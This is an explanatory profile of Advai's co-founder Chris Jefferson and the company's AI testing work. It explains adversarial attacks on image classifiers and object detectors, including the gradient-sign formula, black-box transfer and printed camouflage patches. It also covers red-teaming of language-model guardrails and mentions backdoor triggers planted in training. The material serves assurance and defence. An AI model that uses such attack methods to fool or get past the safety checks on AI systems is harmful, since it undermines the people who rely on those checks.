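# Chris Jefferson, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI testing company Advai

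## Who is Chris Jefferson, and how did he come to found Advai?

Chris Jefferson is a British technologist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Advai, a London company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems by finding out how they fail. He started it in 2020 with David Sully, a former diplomat who is its chief executive. The UK Ministry of Defence was the first customer. The company now has clients in finance, defence, insurance and the public sector, according to a trade-show listing, FinTech Connect's *Advai*.

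Jefferson is notable mainly because he went into AI testing early. Banks, ministries and armies buy AI systems that they did not build and cannot easily inspect, and they need a way to know when those systems will fail. Few companies offered this kind of testing in 2020. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study by the government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), credits Advai with building the UK's first dedicated capability of this kind, before the boom in generative AI. DASA funded Advai's early projects, so it was praising its own investment.

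### Assurance, robustness and attack

This work is called AI assurance, and it involves testing, measuring and documenting an AI system so that others can judge whether to trust it for a given use. Software that matches faces well enough to sort holiday photographs may be unfit to decide who can open a bank account. Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, an article on Advai's website, lists the eleven types of technique in a UK government catalogue, including performance testing, bias audit, risk assessment and certification. Carruthers also advises that "you probably shouldn't mark your own homework", which is good advice and also how outside testers sell their services. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers the obstacles to a trustworthy market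 in outside assurance and what government could do to support one.

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, by accident or by design. Developers mostly tune their models for accuracy, the share of right answers on a set of test examples. Advai points out on its website that an accuracy score holds only for that moment and that test data. A vision system trained on pictures taken in clear daylight can score very well on similar pictures and still miss a lorry in fog. People in this field call each distinct way a system goes wrong a failure mode, such as a vision system missing an object in fog or a chatbot inventing a fact.

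Fog can make a model fail by accident, but people can also cause failures on purpose. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs or data designed to make a machine-learning model fail, and of defences against them. An image classifier calculates a label from the brightness of each pixel. An attacker can work out which small changes to the pixels push that calculation hardest towards a wrong label, and make only those. A person looking at the picture may not notice them. Sully gave DASA a military example, in which an AI-guided drone mistakes a van for a tree. A tester can run the same search as an attacker to find a model's weaknesses before anyone depends on it. DASA compares this to testing safety equipment, where the buyer wants to know under what conditions it will fail.

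### What is known of his earlier career

Nearly everything public about Jefferson's life before Advai comes from conference speaker biographies, which speakers or their employers usually supply. According to the Anchor Group's *Chris Jefferson*, online by November 2024, he had more than fifteen years' experience in IT systems and specialised in cloud technology and in deploying risk-management products for global financial institutions. He also holds a master's degree in AI and machine learning. By October 2025, almost the same text had appeared in AI Data Analytics Network's *Chris Jefferson*, with the fifteen years changed to "almost 20". A newer biography from the same network, in a copy from June 2026, describes his experience more broadly as almost twenty years in financial services and technology.

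None of these biographies includes an employer, a university or a date. If "almost 20 years" was right in late 2025, Jefferson started work around 2006, about fourteen years before he co-founded the company, but this is a rough estimate based on a round number.

The missing date of the master's degree is the more annoying gap, because it would help explain how a man who worked on risk systems became the technical head of an AI testing company. If he took the degree before 2020, he came to Advai with formal training in the systems he proposed to break, and his move out of financial IT looks planned. If he took it afterwards, he learned the subject on the job and got the qualification along the way.

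The earliest biography accompanies PECB's *Managing ISO 31000 Framework in AI Systems* (2023), an August webinar that Jefferson presented with Nick Frost, co-founder of the consultancy CRMG. It does not mention finance. It describes his work as applying defensive techniques to protect AI and machine-learning applications from people who would exploit them. The work involves DevOps, which combines developing software with running it, and MLOps, the practices used to build, deploy and monitor machine-learning models. The aim was to make products that behave consistently in the cloud, on a customer's own computers and on "edge" devices, which are small machines located where the data is produced.

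The omission is a little odd, since ISO 31000 is the international standard for risk management and a background in banks' risk systems would have interested that audience. It probably means only that short biographies leave things out. Still, the dated sources that mention his years in finance all come from 2024 or later, by which time Advai had been trading for four years.

### How the company began

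Companies House's *ADVAI LTD*, an entry in the official register of UK companies, lists Jefferson and Sully as directors from 31 March 2020, each with the occupation "business owner". Endole's *Advai Ltd*, a commercial page built on the register's data, gives the same day as the date of incorporation. *Advai careers*, a page on the recruitment site Wellfound, also lists the two men as founders and 2020 as the founding year.

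According to the company's own account, which Carruthers set down in the September 2024 article, the idea for Advai was Sully's. As a diplomat he worked on how governments adopt technology, and he was surprised by how many people talked about the benefits of AI with little grasp of how it might go wrong or what to do when it did. He wanted to know whether someone could deliberately make an AI system fail, what would follow if it behaved unexpectedly, and how anyone would measure the effect. Nobody really had answers. He took the matter to Jefferson, who was then working on IT systems that managed risk in the financial sector.

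The two began to build software that would test, evaluate and monitor specific functions of individual AI systems. They made it "containerised", which means that each program is packaged with everything it needs to run, so it works the same way on a customer's machines as on the developer's. This suits the testing of AI systems that their owners will not allow off their premises. Carruthers writes that at first only the Ministry of Defence wanted such tests. DASA's funding began in the year the company was founded.

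Sully has told his side of the founding story more than once. "Nobody was asking what happens when AI goes wrong", he told DASA. His 2024 speaker biography from ISG, a technology research and advisory firm, says he noticed a lack of AI assurance mechanisms during his diplomatic career. The versions agree, which is to be expected because they all come from Sully or the company he runs, and all date from at least four years after the event. Carruthers does not explain how Sully and Jefferson knew each other, or what Jefferson thought of Sully's question when he first heard it.

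The link between financial risk and broken AI therefore comes from the company's own account. Carruthers makes it in passing, remarking that the financial sector is almost synonymous with managed risk. The link is plausible, since banks have long run stress tests, in which they suppose a crash in house prices or a jump in interest rates and calculate what they would lose. Stress-testing a model is similar, in that testers introduce fog or a forged photograph and see what the model does. The programme for Jefferson's PECB webinar also listed stress testing as a way to evaluate exposure to risk. But this similarity does not show that work on financial risk led Jefferson to AI testing, and none of the biographies claims that it did.

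Jefferson's own account is shorter and doesn't mention finance. He gave it in a talk in London in July 2023, and *Aligning MLOps with Regulatory Principles* (Carruthers, 2023) is an edited write-up of that talk. He introduced himself only as one of the founders and said the company had spent three years working on what causes AI to fail and how to measure and mitigate those failures. They had started with adversarial AI, by which he meant using AI to break systems, and had since learned that this was "just a part of understanding AI system failure".

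The remark describes a change of mind. Testing a model only by attacking it finds the failures an attacker could cause, but it can miss a model that does badly on ordinary inputs or treats some groups of people worse than others. By 2023 Jefferson was sorting failure modes into four broad classes (performance, adversarial, bias and ethical), of which the company had originally specialised in the adversarial. He spoke for the company throughout the talk, as "we", and did not explain why he personally took up adversarial machine learning or whether he had encountered it before Sully approached him.

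### Jefferson's job and Sully's

Sully trained in negotiation. Singapore FinTech Festival says he spent more than ten years as a UK diplomat, working on technology, multilateral arms control, future threats and cross-government projects. That experience is useful for selling to the Ministry of Defence, and he does most of the company's public speaking. Advai's *Company News*, a list of the firm's mentions and public appearances from 2022 to 2025, includes Sully writing about the lack of clear rules for adopting AI, outlining AI threats on the battlefield and judging a cyber-security competition. It mentions Jefferson once, for the London talk. DASA's case study quotes Sully at length and does not mention Jefferson.

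Jefferson leads a research team that identifies failure modes and works out how to mitigate them, according to the Anchor Group. *MLOps London July*, Seldon's report on the 2023 talk it hosted, describes a team that researches where models go wrong instead of simply trying to maximise accuracy. Advai's slogan for this approach is "We don't make AI, we break it". The company acknowledges on its website that a client's data scientists can at first think its testers have been sent to mark their homework.

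Jefferson's 2026 biography on AI Data Analytics Network has a different emphasis. It describes him as responsible for "scaling tools and services" that draw on research into the main failure modes, which means turning the researchers' findings into products that many customers can use. His work may have changed as the company grew, or the biography may only have been reworded. His 2023 PECB biography also covered engineering, mentioning products for several platforms.

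His public appearances fit the technical role. EPCC's *Supercharging AI through an innovative data partnership* (2025) introduces a podcast in which he talks with Professor Mark Parsons, the director of EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. Advai has used the centre's machines to run models on very large datasets. The biographies don't credit Jefferson with a particular method, tool or finding. He leads a team, and not everything Advai has made is his. For example, Advai lists Damian Ruck as a contributor to an AI safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons in April 2024.

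Jonathan Luff was the board's third member for about three years. He became a director on 6 October 2022, according to Companies House, and resigned on 4 December 2025, according to Endole, which also connects him with Cylon Limited, Cylon Investments and Epsilon Advisory Partners. Both founders remain on the board. They are also "persons with significant control", the term in UK company law for people who own or direct a large part of a company. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, another page of register data, puts each founder's holding above 25 per cent, so Jefferson is one of the company's two principal owners as well as its head of technology. The firm remains small, with 21 employees in the year to March 2025, six more than the year before.

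In May 2026 CorpSignals listed Advai as active, with two directors who had each served six years. The June 2026 copy of Jefferson's conference biography still lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer, and no report of his leaving had appeared by early December 2026.

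## How does Advai find out where an AI system fails?

Advai looks for both accidental failures, such as the lorry missed in fog, and failures that an attacker could cause. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, an entry in the government's catalogue of assurance techniques, calls these "natural" and "adversarial" vulnerabilities. Adversarial failures are harder to understand than natural ones, and the reason for them is mostly arithmetic.

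### Why a tiny change can fool a classifier

To a classifier, a picture is a list of many thousands of numbers. No single number matters much, but an attacker can push them all in the harmful direction at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this into what is now the textbook formula:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x' is the altered one. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇L gives, for each number in x, how fast the loss rises or falls as that number goes up. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each of those rates. The size of the change is ε, which is small enough to escape notice. Every number in the picture therefore moves by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse.

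A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then chooses a label according to whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose a positive score means "van", and a photograph of a van scores +3. The classifier has 1,000 inputs, and its weights average 0.5 in size (some positive, some negative). Changing one input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.005 on average, so changing all 1,000 reduces it by 5. The score drops from +3 to −2, and the classifier no longer labels the photograph "van".

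Random changes of the same size would barely move the score, because their effects mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.5 in size, random changes of 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.16. This is why a model can cope with a grainy picture and still fail on one that looks clean.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. They used a fairly large ε, but people could still read the digits easily.

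They argued that deep networks, though far more complicated, fail in the same way because they too behave largely linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which networks behaved less linearly in the attacked direction than in a random one. The attack still works on deep networks, but the arithmetic above is only part of the reason. Advai's *Assurance through Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still gave the linear explanation. It also gave a reason that doesn't depend on linearity, which is that developers train models to do well on average and pay little attention to the worst case.

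### Closed systems and printed patches

Calculating the gradient requires white-box testing, in which the tester can see inside the model. In black-box testing, the tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Advai's *Research overview* treats white-box access as a matter of degree, since a client may share the model but withhold the training data. A change designed to fool one model often fools others, and Advai's black-box tests rely on this.

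The company tried a black-box attack early on. *Fooling an Image Classifier with Adversarial AI* (Ruck, 2021) describes a test on a free online service that gave an 84 per cent chance that a picture of three Star Wars characters showed "people". After Ruck altered the picture in ways invisible to the eye, the service labelled it a landscape. He had no access to the model and stayed within the daily limit for free users. The test used one picture and one service, so it shows that such an attack was possible but is little evidence of how often it would work.

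All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. To hide a real vehicle from a camera, an attacker has to put the pattern on or near the vehicle, and the pattern must still work when printed, in changing light and from different angles. Advai worked on printable patches of this kind with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, and by April 2025 was finishing a second phase. Sully told DASA that Advai could produce such textures using either black-box or white-box methods, and could make them resemble existing patterns so that they would not look out of place to a human observer. DASA's account includes no success rate.

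A former Advai researcher describes what may be the same work on a personal web page, *3D Adversarial Camouflage*, though the page does not mention Dstl. The aim was to design a vehicle pattern that looked like ordinary military camouflage and defeated object detectors, models that find and label objects in a picture. The researcher claims the strongest result on record for a three-dimensional physical attack, but outsiders cannot check the claim because a non-disclosure agreement covers the method and the figures.

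Independent work suggests that the general claim is sound, but that results depend heavily on the details. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches for three cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle fell to between roughly 20 and 75 per cent of its usual level. The arrangement that worked best on screen was not the one that worked best outdoors. Woo and Lee also had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, which made the attack easier.

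IQT, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, points out in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that a patch may fool a detector and still be easy to spot as a patch. Sully's remark about textures that resemble existing patterns partly answers this objection, since it deals with human observers, but it doesn't settle whether a second program built to look for patches would find them.

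### The study of five detectors

Advai has published more about a study of five open-source object detectors. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber-security agency, sponsored and oversaw the study. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) describes how the team took images from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, and changed each pixel by 1 per cent of its range, or about two and a half steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They then compared how well each detector did on the original and altered images. DETR held up best and YOLOv5 worst, with Faster R-CNN in between. The scores appear only in charts, and Carruthers does not give the number of images.

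The team also tried a simple defence, which was to compress every incoming picture as a JPEG. JPEG compression makes an image file smaller by discarding fine detail, which here included much of the attack. This restored a good deal of the detectors' performance. Comparing a detector's answers before and after compression could also expose a doctored image. Carruthers says the defence works against attackers who use the model's gradients, but cautions that it may do less against those who work from outputs alone.

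Carruthers also warns that the ranking could change in other situations, and a newer study supports this. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran several recent attacks against seven detectors. The strongest attack cut DETR's score by about 90 per cent, even though the team had computed the changes on other models. It altered pixels by up to seven steps out of 255, a harsher test than Advai's, but a buyer who had chosen DETR because it came first in 2024 would not have expected so large a drop. DINO, a later detector, lost between 15 and 40 per cent, but its true weakness may be greater because the team never computed an attack on DINO itself.

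### From the intended use to the boundary

Advai's method for clients is broader than these experiments. Most public information about it comes from the eight entries the company had placed by September 2024 in DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a government catalogue. The catalogue carries a notice that inclusion is not a government endorsement of a technique or a company. The entries are a good guide to what Advai offers, but because the company wrote them, they are weak evidence of how well its method works.

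Advai first establishes what systems a client has, what they are for, where they run, what rules apply and how much risk the client will accept. In his July 2023 talk, which Carruthers wrote up, Jefferson similarly advised working out from the context how a system could affect people, assigning it a level of risk, and tracking measures that suit the use. For example, missing a lorry matters more when a system controls an automatic barrier than when it surveys traffic. Some of this depends on judgement. Advai concedes in its *Regulatory Aligned AI Deployment Framework* that it has no metric to show that a client has picked the right regulations, and calls the approach "fundamentally a subjective" one.

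Testers next apply natural stress by taking pictures whose right answers they know and degrading them in ways that occur in real life. OECD's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, a copy of another Advai entry, lists camera noise, lighting and rotation, and Advai mentions fog elsewhere. Testers then apply adversarial stress, using the kinds of attack described above.

The results should show where the system stops being good enough. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of lorries in clear air, 90 per cent in light fog and 60 per cent in thick fog, and the client needs at least 90. Light fog is then its operational boundary, the limit of the conditions in which it has been shown to work acceptably. A real system has many such limits, and they interact. A detector that works in fog and in darkness may not work on a foggy night. Advai has published no formula for setting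 the boundaries. It says clients need in-house expertise to weigh the failures against their own appetite for risk, and that very strict boundaries can stop a system from adapting to new data.

A client can then retrain the model, restrict its use or monitor it. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) describes Advai's work for an anonymous security firm whose system had to pick out objects in cluttered, poor-quality images. Advai found an unbalanced training set with misleading labels, and weak results on objects and situations outside the training data. It recommended more varied training examples and a way for the system to recognise when a scene was beyond its scope. It also noticed information that would let users reverse-engineer the model, and advised the client to secure the AI's physical container to keep data and analyses confidential. The case study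 contains no before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show how much the advice helped.

Winter and colleagues do give figures for retraining. They trained the object detector YOLOv3 further on images altered by a general attack that disrupts both the finding and the labelling of objects, a strong attack on the labels alone, or a mixture of the two. The scores below are mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects, where 100 is perfect.

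| Further training | Ordinary images | General attack | Labelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| On the general attack | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| On the labelling attack | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| On a 75/25 mixture | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Retraining clearly works, and the mixture lowers scores on ordinary images by less than three points. But a model hardened against one attack remains noticeably weaker against the other, and the researchers already had both attacks.

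Restricting use means telling operators when not to rely on the system, or having the software reject those cases. Monitoring is meant to detect changes after deployment. Advai's framework includes checks for drift, the gradual movement of live data away from the training data. The company's testing workbench, Advai Versus, includes tools to recognise attacks in progress. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool made with Dstl for defence AI projects, likewise treats robustness as something teams must keep reassessing as a system or its setting changes.

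### Four classes of failure

Jefferson's four classes of failure (performance, adversarial, bias and ethical) apply throughout this process. In his 2023 talk, he put the accuracy of a system's answers under performance. Testers can measure bias by comparing a system's error rates for different groups of people.

The classes overlap in one portfolio entry, Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*. Advai tested whether fake or manipulated images could get past a system that checks people's identity by their faces. The attacks also exposed biases connected with beards, glasses and sex-based features, and Advai recommended more diverse training data. A tester who checked only the overall accuracy score could have missed both problems.

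Jefferson told his audience that ethical failure was "more complex" than the other three classes, which were mostly technical and easier to measure. He thought that understanding a system's ethical limitations would allow "rudimentary measures" of them. He seems right about the difficulty. Even if a facial verification system were accurate, secure and equally reliable for everyone, people could still object to its use in a school canteen, and measuring its error rate would not settle the argument.

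### Language models and untried inputs

Language models are harder to test. A tester can brighten a pixel by 1 per cent but cannot change a word by 1 per cent, so the search for a harmful input has to go through whole words or fragments of them. Advai reported in 2023 that the inputs found this way often look like gibberish. A detector either finds the lorry or doesn't, but a chatbot's output is open-ended, so the client has to define bad answers before anyone can count them. Advai noted in its *Journal* in November 2023 that adding vision can make matters worse. This is probably because it gives attackers pixels to work with again.

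Advai tested and strengthened guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep a model's output within bounds. In *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, published in December 2023, the company says it tuned its attacks across models of different designs, so that they would apply to many products, and used the results to "immunise" clients' models against similar attacks. But it also says there is no guarantee the measures will be fully effective, and that they "simply skew the risk calculation" in favour of deployment. That year, Jefferson also suggested having two open-source models check each other's answers. He said this could produce a rudimentary score, but that such methods were not perfect.

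That modesty now has mathematical support. In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, he extended the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of axioms cannot capture all of mathematics without contradiction. A developer can add a guardrail for each prompt that gets through, but some other prompt will always defeat the enlarged set. The proof does not provide a way to find that prompt or show that finding it will be easy.

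Vassilev's theorem is about prompts, but vision systems also have more possible inputs than anyone can try. In the 1,000-input example above, moving each input up or down by 0.01 gives about 10^301 different pictures. For a linear classifier, a tester can calculate the worst of them. For a deep network, a failed search may only mean that the tester did not search well enough. Winter and colleagues point out that some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against a defined class of attack and up to a set size. Hidden triggers that an attacker might have planted in a model during training are even harder to test for. The US National Academies, in a study of AI testing for the Air Force, judged it intractable to test for all of them and recommended monitoring the system while it runs.

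Advai acknowledges in its entry on operational boundaries that adversarial testing is "not exhaustive". A pass therefore means only that the system withstood the tests it was given. It does not guarantee that the system is safe, particularly if it faces determined attackers or is an AI agent that can act on a bad instruction.

The tests can still help someone decide what to buy. Advai (2024) compares its method to crash testing, and the comparison is fair in that crash test results help a driver choose between two cars, even though no test covers every accident. In the facial verification work, Advai produced a comparative rating that non-technical buyers could use to choose a supplier, and its later AI Model Arena for government is based on the same idea. Vassilev also thinks testing is worth the money, and he recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to guardrails and plans for quick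 recovery to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

The comparison with cars is weakest where an attacker can choose how to make the system fail. DETR did well in one study and badly in another because the studies used different attacks. A buyer given a robustness rating should therefore ask which attacks and conditions the testers used, how closely those match the intended use, and when the tests were last repeated.

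## How did Advai grow into defence and government work?

Advai says it began with the Ministry of Defence as its only customer. DASA started funding Advai's projects in 2020, and the supercomputing centre EPCC (2024) describes the company as having "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts".

According to DASA, Advai's early projects involved finding ways to confuse AI systems, both computer vision and text-processing software, without people noticing. The printable patches for Dstl came next. DASA also credits Advai with a system that retrains AI models automatically in the field, but doesn't mention any unit that uses it.

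DASA gives no total for its spending, but two of the contracts are public. Contracts Finder (2022), a government register, lists one worth £296,415, from September 2022 to September 2023. Contracts Finder (2023) lists another worth £314,434, from January to December 2023. Together they come to about £611,000, a lot for such a small company.

DASA funded Advai, and its case study of that investment quotes Sully thanking DASA for its "early vision". The claim that this funding gave Advai a head start on generative AI is believable. DASA dates the boom to 2021, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Advai had longer to prepare than DASA suggests. It is harder to judge how much of the early work carried over, since attacks on images don't transfer neatly to text.

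### Beyond the first customer

Work for other parts of government followed in 2023. Advai says it became a Cabinet Office approved partner in July. On 18 October it announced that it had been selected by the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team studying the risks of the most advanced AI models. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the following month. Advai says five trade publications covered the announcement within ten days. Its news list does not give the value of the work or any findings from it.

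In January 2024, Advai contributed to an Alan Turing Institute report on generative AI in national security. In February it announced that it would teach adversarial AI to the British Army through the Army Cyber Association. According to DASA, it was also an examiner in that year's Defence Cyber Marvel, a competition the association organises. These jobs were modest, but they made Advai familiar to the people who would later have to decide whether to trust an AI system.

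Advai's partnership with EPCC, announced on 1 May 2024, gave it access to the Edinburgh International Data Facility, which has £110 million of investment over ten years. Advai was one of the facility's early commercial users. Finding inputs that break a large language model can require running the model a very large number of times, and few small companies own the computers for that. The partnership's stated aim was to explore where the most complex generative systems fail, but the announcement came before the research and contains no results.

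On 26 March 2025 Advai demonstrated its technology to the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at Wellington Barracks in London. DASA published its case study six days later. The visit shows that by then the ministry wanted to show off Advai, though the ministers were not testing its technology.

### The AI Model Arena

Advai's most important government project is the AI Model Arena, a platform where the ministry can test competing suppliers' AI models side by side. Fawcett (2025) describes the problem the platform is meant to solve in *The AI Model Arena*, an article on Advai's website. Suppliers give slick demonstrations and make optimistic claims, and officials rely on individual experts to review complex systems one at a time. Pilot projects are slow and expensive, and often don't produce enough evidence for a decision.

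Separate demonstrations are also hard to compare. Suppose one supplier's detector finds 96 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 55 per cent in rain, while a rival's finds 90 and 84 per cent. The first looks better if each supplier brings its own footage of a sunny day. A buyer who expects rain will choose the second after seeing both tested on the same footage from clear and rainy days.

Work on the Arena starts with a use case, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. Advai and the customer design tests to produce the evidence needed for a purchase. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which programs exchange data, so the platform can run the same tests on every model. Fawcett groups these tests into reliability under normal conditions, robustness under unusual ones, and security against attacks.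 Robustness here excludes deliberate attacks, which the term usually includes. The scores go to a secure dashboard with live leaderboards.

The method grew out of earlier work for the Royal Navy. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published on 10 November 2025, the ministry first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers during that work. Its partners were Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems. The ministry did not publish how many models were tested or whether the Navy bought the winner.

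The Arena launched in November as a pilot for the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), the ministry's unit for promoting AI across the armed forces. The other partner was the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The ministry added performance as a fourth category and said the Arena could assess up to 100 models at once. Suppliers would receive feedback, and the best would go forward to the ministry's innovation schemes.

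A ministry spokesperson explained the promised "level playing field" in *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025), a report from DSEI Gateway, the news service of a defence trade show. Every supplier would get the same problem and be assessed automatically against the same criteria. This should help a small company that has a good model but no sales department.

Some of the advertised benefits need more evidence. Fawcett says the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but doesn't identify the pilot used for comparison. The Ministry of Defence says the method will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews, but adds in the same announcement that models that get through will face more comprehensive testing. The second statement is easier to believe, and it makes the Arena a way to choose candidates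 for closer inspection.

Fawcett criticises ordinary benchmarks because developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it reliable. Suppliers could do the same in the Arena by using the feedback on one submission to prepare the next, unless Advai keeps changing the tests or holds some back. Neither Fawcett nor the ministry explains how the Arena prevents this.

### What has happened since it opened

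The ministry wanted the Arena running by March 2026 and seems to have met that date. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the Arena went live that month. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls it "recently launched" but still a pilot. The Arena has no permanent status, no published plan that suppliers can prepare for, and no settled way to use its results in checks after a system enters service.

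By September the ministry was using it to choose suppliers for a weapons-related programme. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*, published on 3 September 2026, opened a competition for computer vision on autonomous drones that would operate in a swarm over land. Suppliers would compete on how well their models detected military objects, not on written proposals alone. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a commercial tender-tracking site, puts the value at £2.5 million.

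According to the ministry's timetable, the first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. In the second, from 14 to 30 October, the remaining suppliers were to work with military users and more representative data. The third, in early 2027, is for rapid development by the suppliers still in the competition. The notice doesn't mention Advai, so the company's part in running it is unclear.

A good score in the Arena may not show how well an AI system will work in use. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London warn that competitions like this struggle to test AI built into a larger platform. A detector on a drone depends on the camera and on how the rest of the swarm uses its output. Hogan Lovells makes a related point with a hypothetical case, in which a defence organisation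 buys a tool to sort sensor data for analysts. A contractor then connects it to another system, and its output contributes to a decision about where to send a drone. The original test could have been sound but not have covered this use.

### Reading the contracts

Advai's best-documented contract is with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA's contract award notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), lists Advai as the sole supplier, at £280,560 before VAT. The contract was due to run from 19 September 2025 to 19 June 2026, with a possible extension to 17 September. The FCA received 141 tenders and assessed seven of them in the final stage.

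AI Live Testing examines the problems that financial firms face before they use AI in live markets. The FCA wants to develop a shared understanding of how to evaluate such systems, from the quality of the input data to the outcomes for customers. Advai provides expert advice on assurance, but the notice does not give it power to certify a bank's AI. The work took the company into the sector where Jefferson spent his earlier career, although the notice does not mention him.

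Advai won a data science contract, one of five supporting DAIC. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), an award notice of 16 December, gives £17.5 million as the total for all five, though the figure is sometimes attached to Advai's name. Capgemini won the work on data and technology, Deloitte on AI assurance, Applied Data Science Partners on generative AI, and Rowden Technologies on battlefield systems. The ministry received 49 tenders and did not publish how much of the total each winner could earn.

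Even the total is only a maximum. An earlier notice, the Ministry of Defence's *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), explains that the ministry would place an initial order with each winner and could place more up to a limit. The ministry planned two-year contracts with an option for a third year. Advai could therefore hold its contract for the full term and receive much less than the maximum.

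Advai won the data science contract and Deloitte won the assurance contract, which is a little surprising. The ministry let each company bid for no more than two of the five contracts, and the award notice does not list the losing bidders, so Advai may have lost to Deloitte or never bid for the assurance work.

The data science contract also goes beyond testing and includes making AI, despite the company's slogan about not making it. Under the July notice, the supplier would develop AI tools as far as an early working version, devise ways to measure and assure them, advise on AI from outside suppliers, and mentor ministry staff, particularly graduates.

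Stotles' *DN772326* (April 2026) lists Advai as a supplier on a £57 million framework for applied science, technology and engineering. A framework sets the terms on which public bodies can place later orders, so the £57 million does not measure Advai's income.

These sums look very large for a company of Advai's size. CorpSignals, the register-data site, listed 15 employees and current assets (cash and other things a company expects to turn into cash within a year) of £1,090,528 in 2026. The staff figure is lower than Endole's 21 and appears to be a year out of date, and the assets figure may be too. If the assets figure is roughly right, the FCA contract alone was worth about a quarter of it. A company this size could not review 100 models by hand, which helps explain why the Arena automates so much.

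### Why defence wants outside testers, and why it hesitates

Karner and colleagues based their account of the market on published material and 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. They found that the intelligence agencies mostly test AI themselves, because they adopted it early and had the skills. The armed forces have "pockets of excellence" but don't have enough specialists, secure computers or data. Several interviewees called outside help critical for defence. Some also thought that using outside help would cost less than building test facilities, at least in the short term.

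Policy adds to the demand for testing. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, requires systems to be tested at the edges of their intended conditions and monitored after they enter service. CSIS notes that a model can test well and then fail six months into operational use as the data changes or adversaries adapt. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. Faster buying leaves officials less time to find out whether a product works.

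The obstacles are just as practical. An outside company may need security clearance to see the data, and officials may be unable to describe the intended use to a company that lacks clearance. Many contracts are short, so a small firm can build a tool for a pilot and have no customer when the pilot ends. Karner and colleagues report that much of the UK's defence funding for autonomy will not arrive until 2027.

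Buyers also struggle to tell a good tester from a bad one. There is no established certification for companies that assure AI, and interviewees used the word "assurance" for anything from a narrow technical test to a whole compliance process. JSP 936 has five levels of risk, and CSIS wants DAIC to publish how much assurance is adequate at each. Until it does, a company like Advai has to persuade each buyer that its tests are good and that they are the right ones.

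The wider UK market for AI assurance is growing. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in it and estimated that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to using AI. These figures cover every sector, and third-party testing firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the forecast is a poor guide to how much defence will spend on companies like Advai.

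### Who pays the tester

Advai calls the Arena independent and "vendor-neutral". "Vendor-neutral" is reasonable if all suppliers face the same tests, but Advai is not financially independent of the ministry. The ministry paid for its first projects, chose it to build the Arena and has now hired it for data science.

This arrangement has an advantage over one in which suppliers pay for their own tests, because the ministry would have to use a bad system and so has good reason to want accurate results. But it also wants to adopt AI quickly, and officials with a deadline may not welcome a finding that every candidate has failed. A tester hoping for the next contract could soften a conclusion, or choose conditions in which at least one model passes. There is no evidence that Advai has done either.

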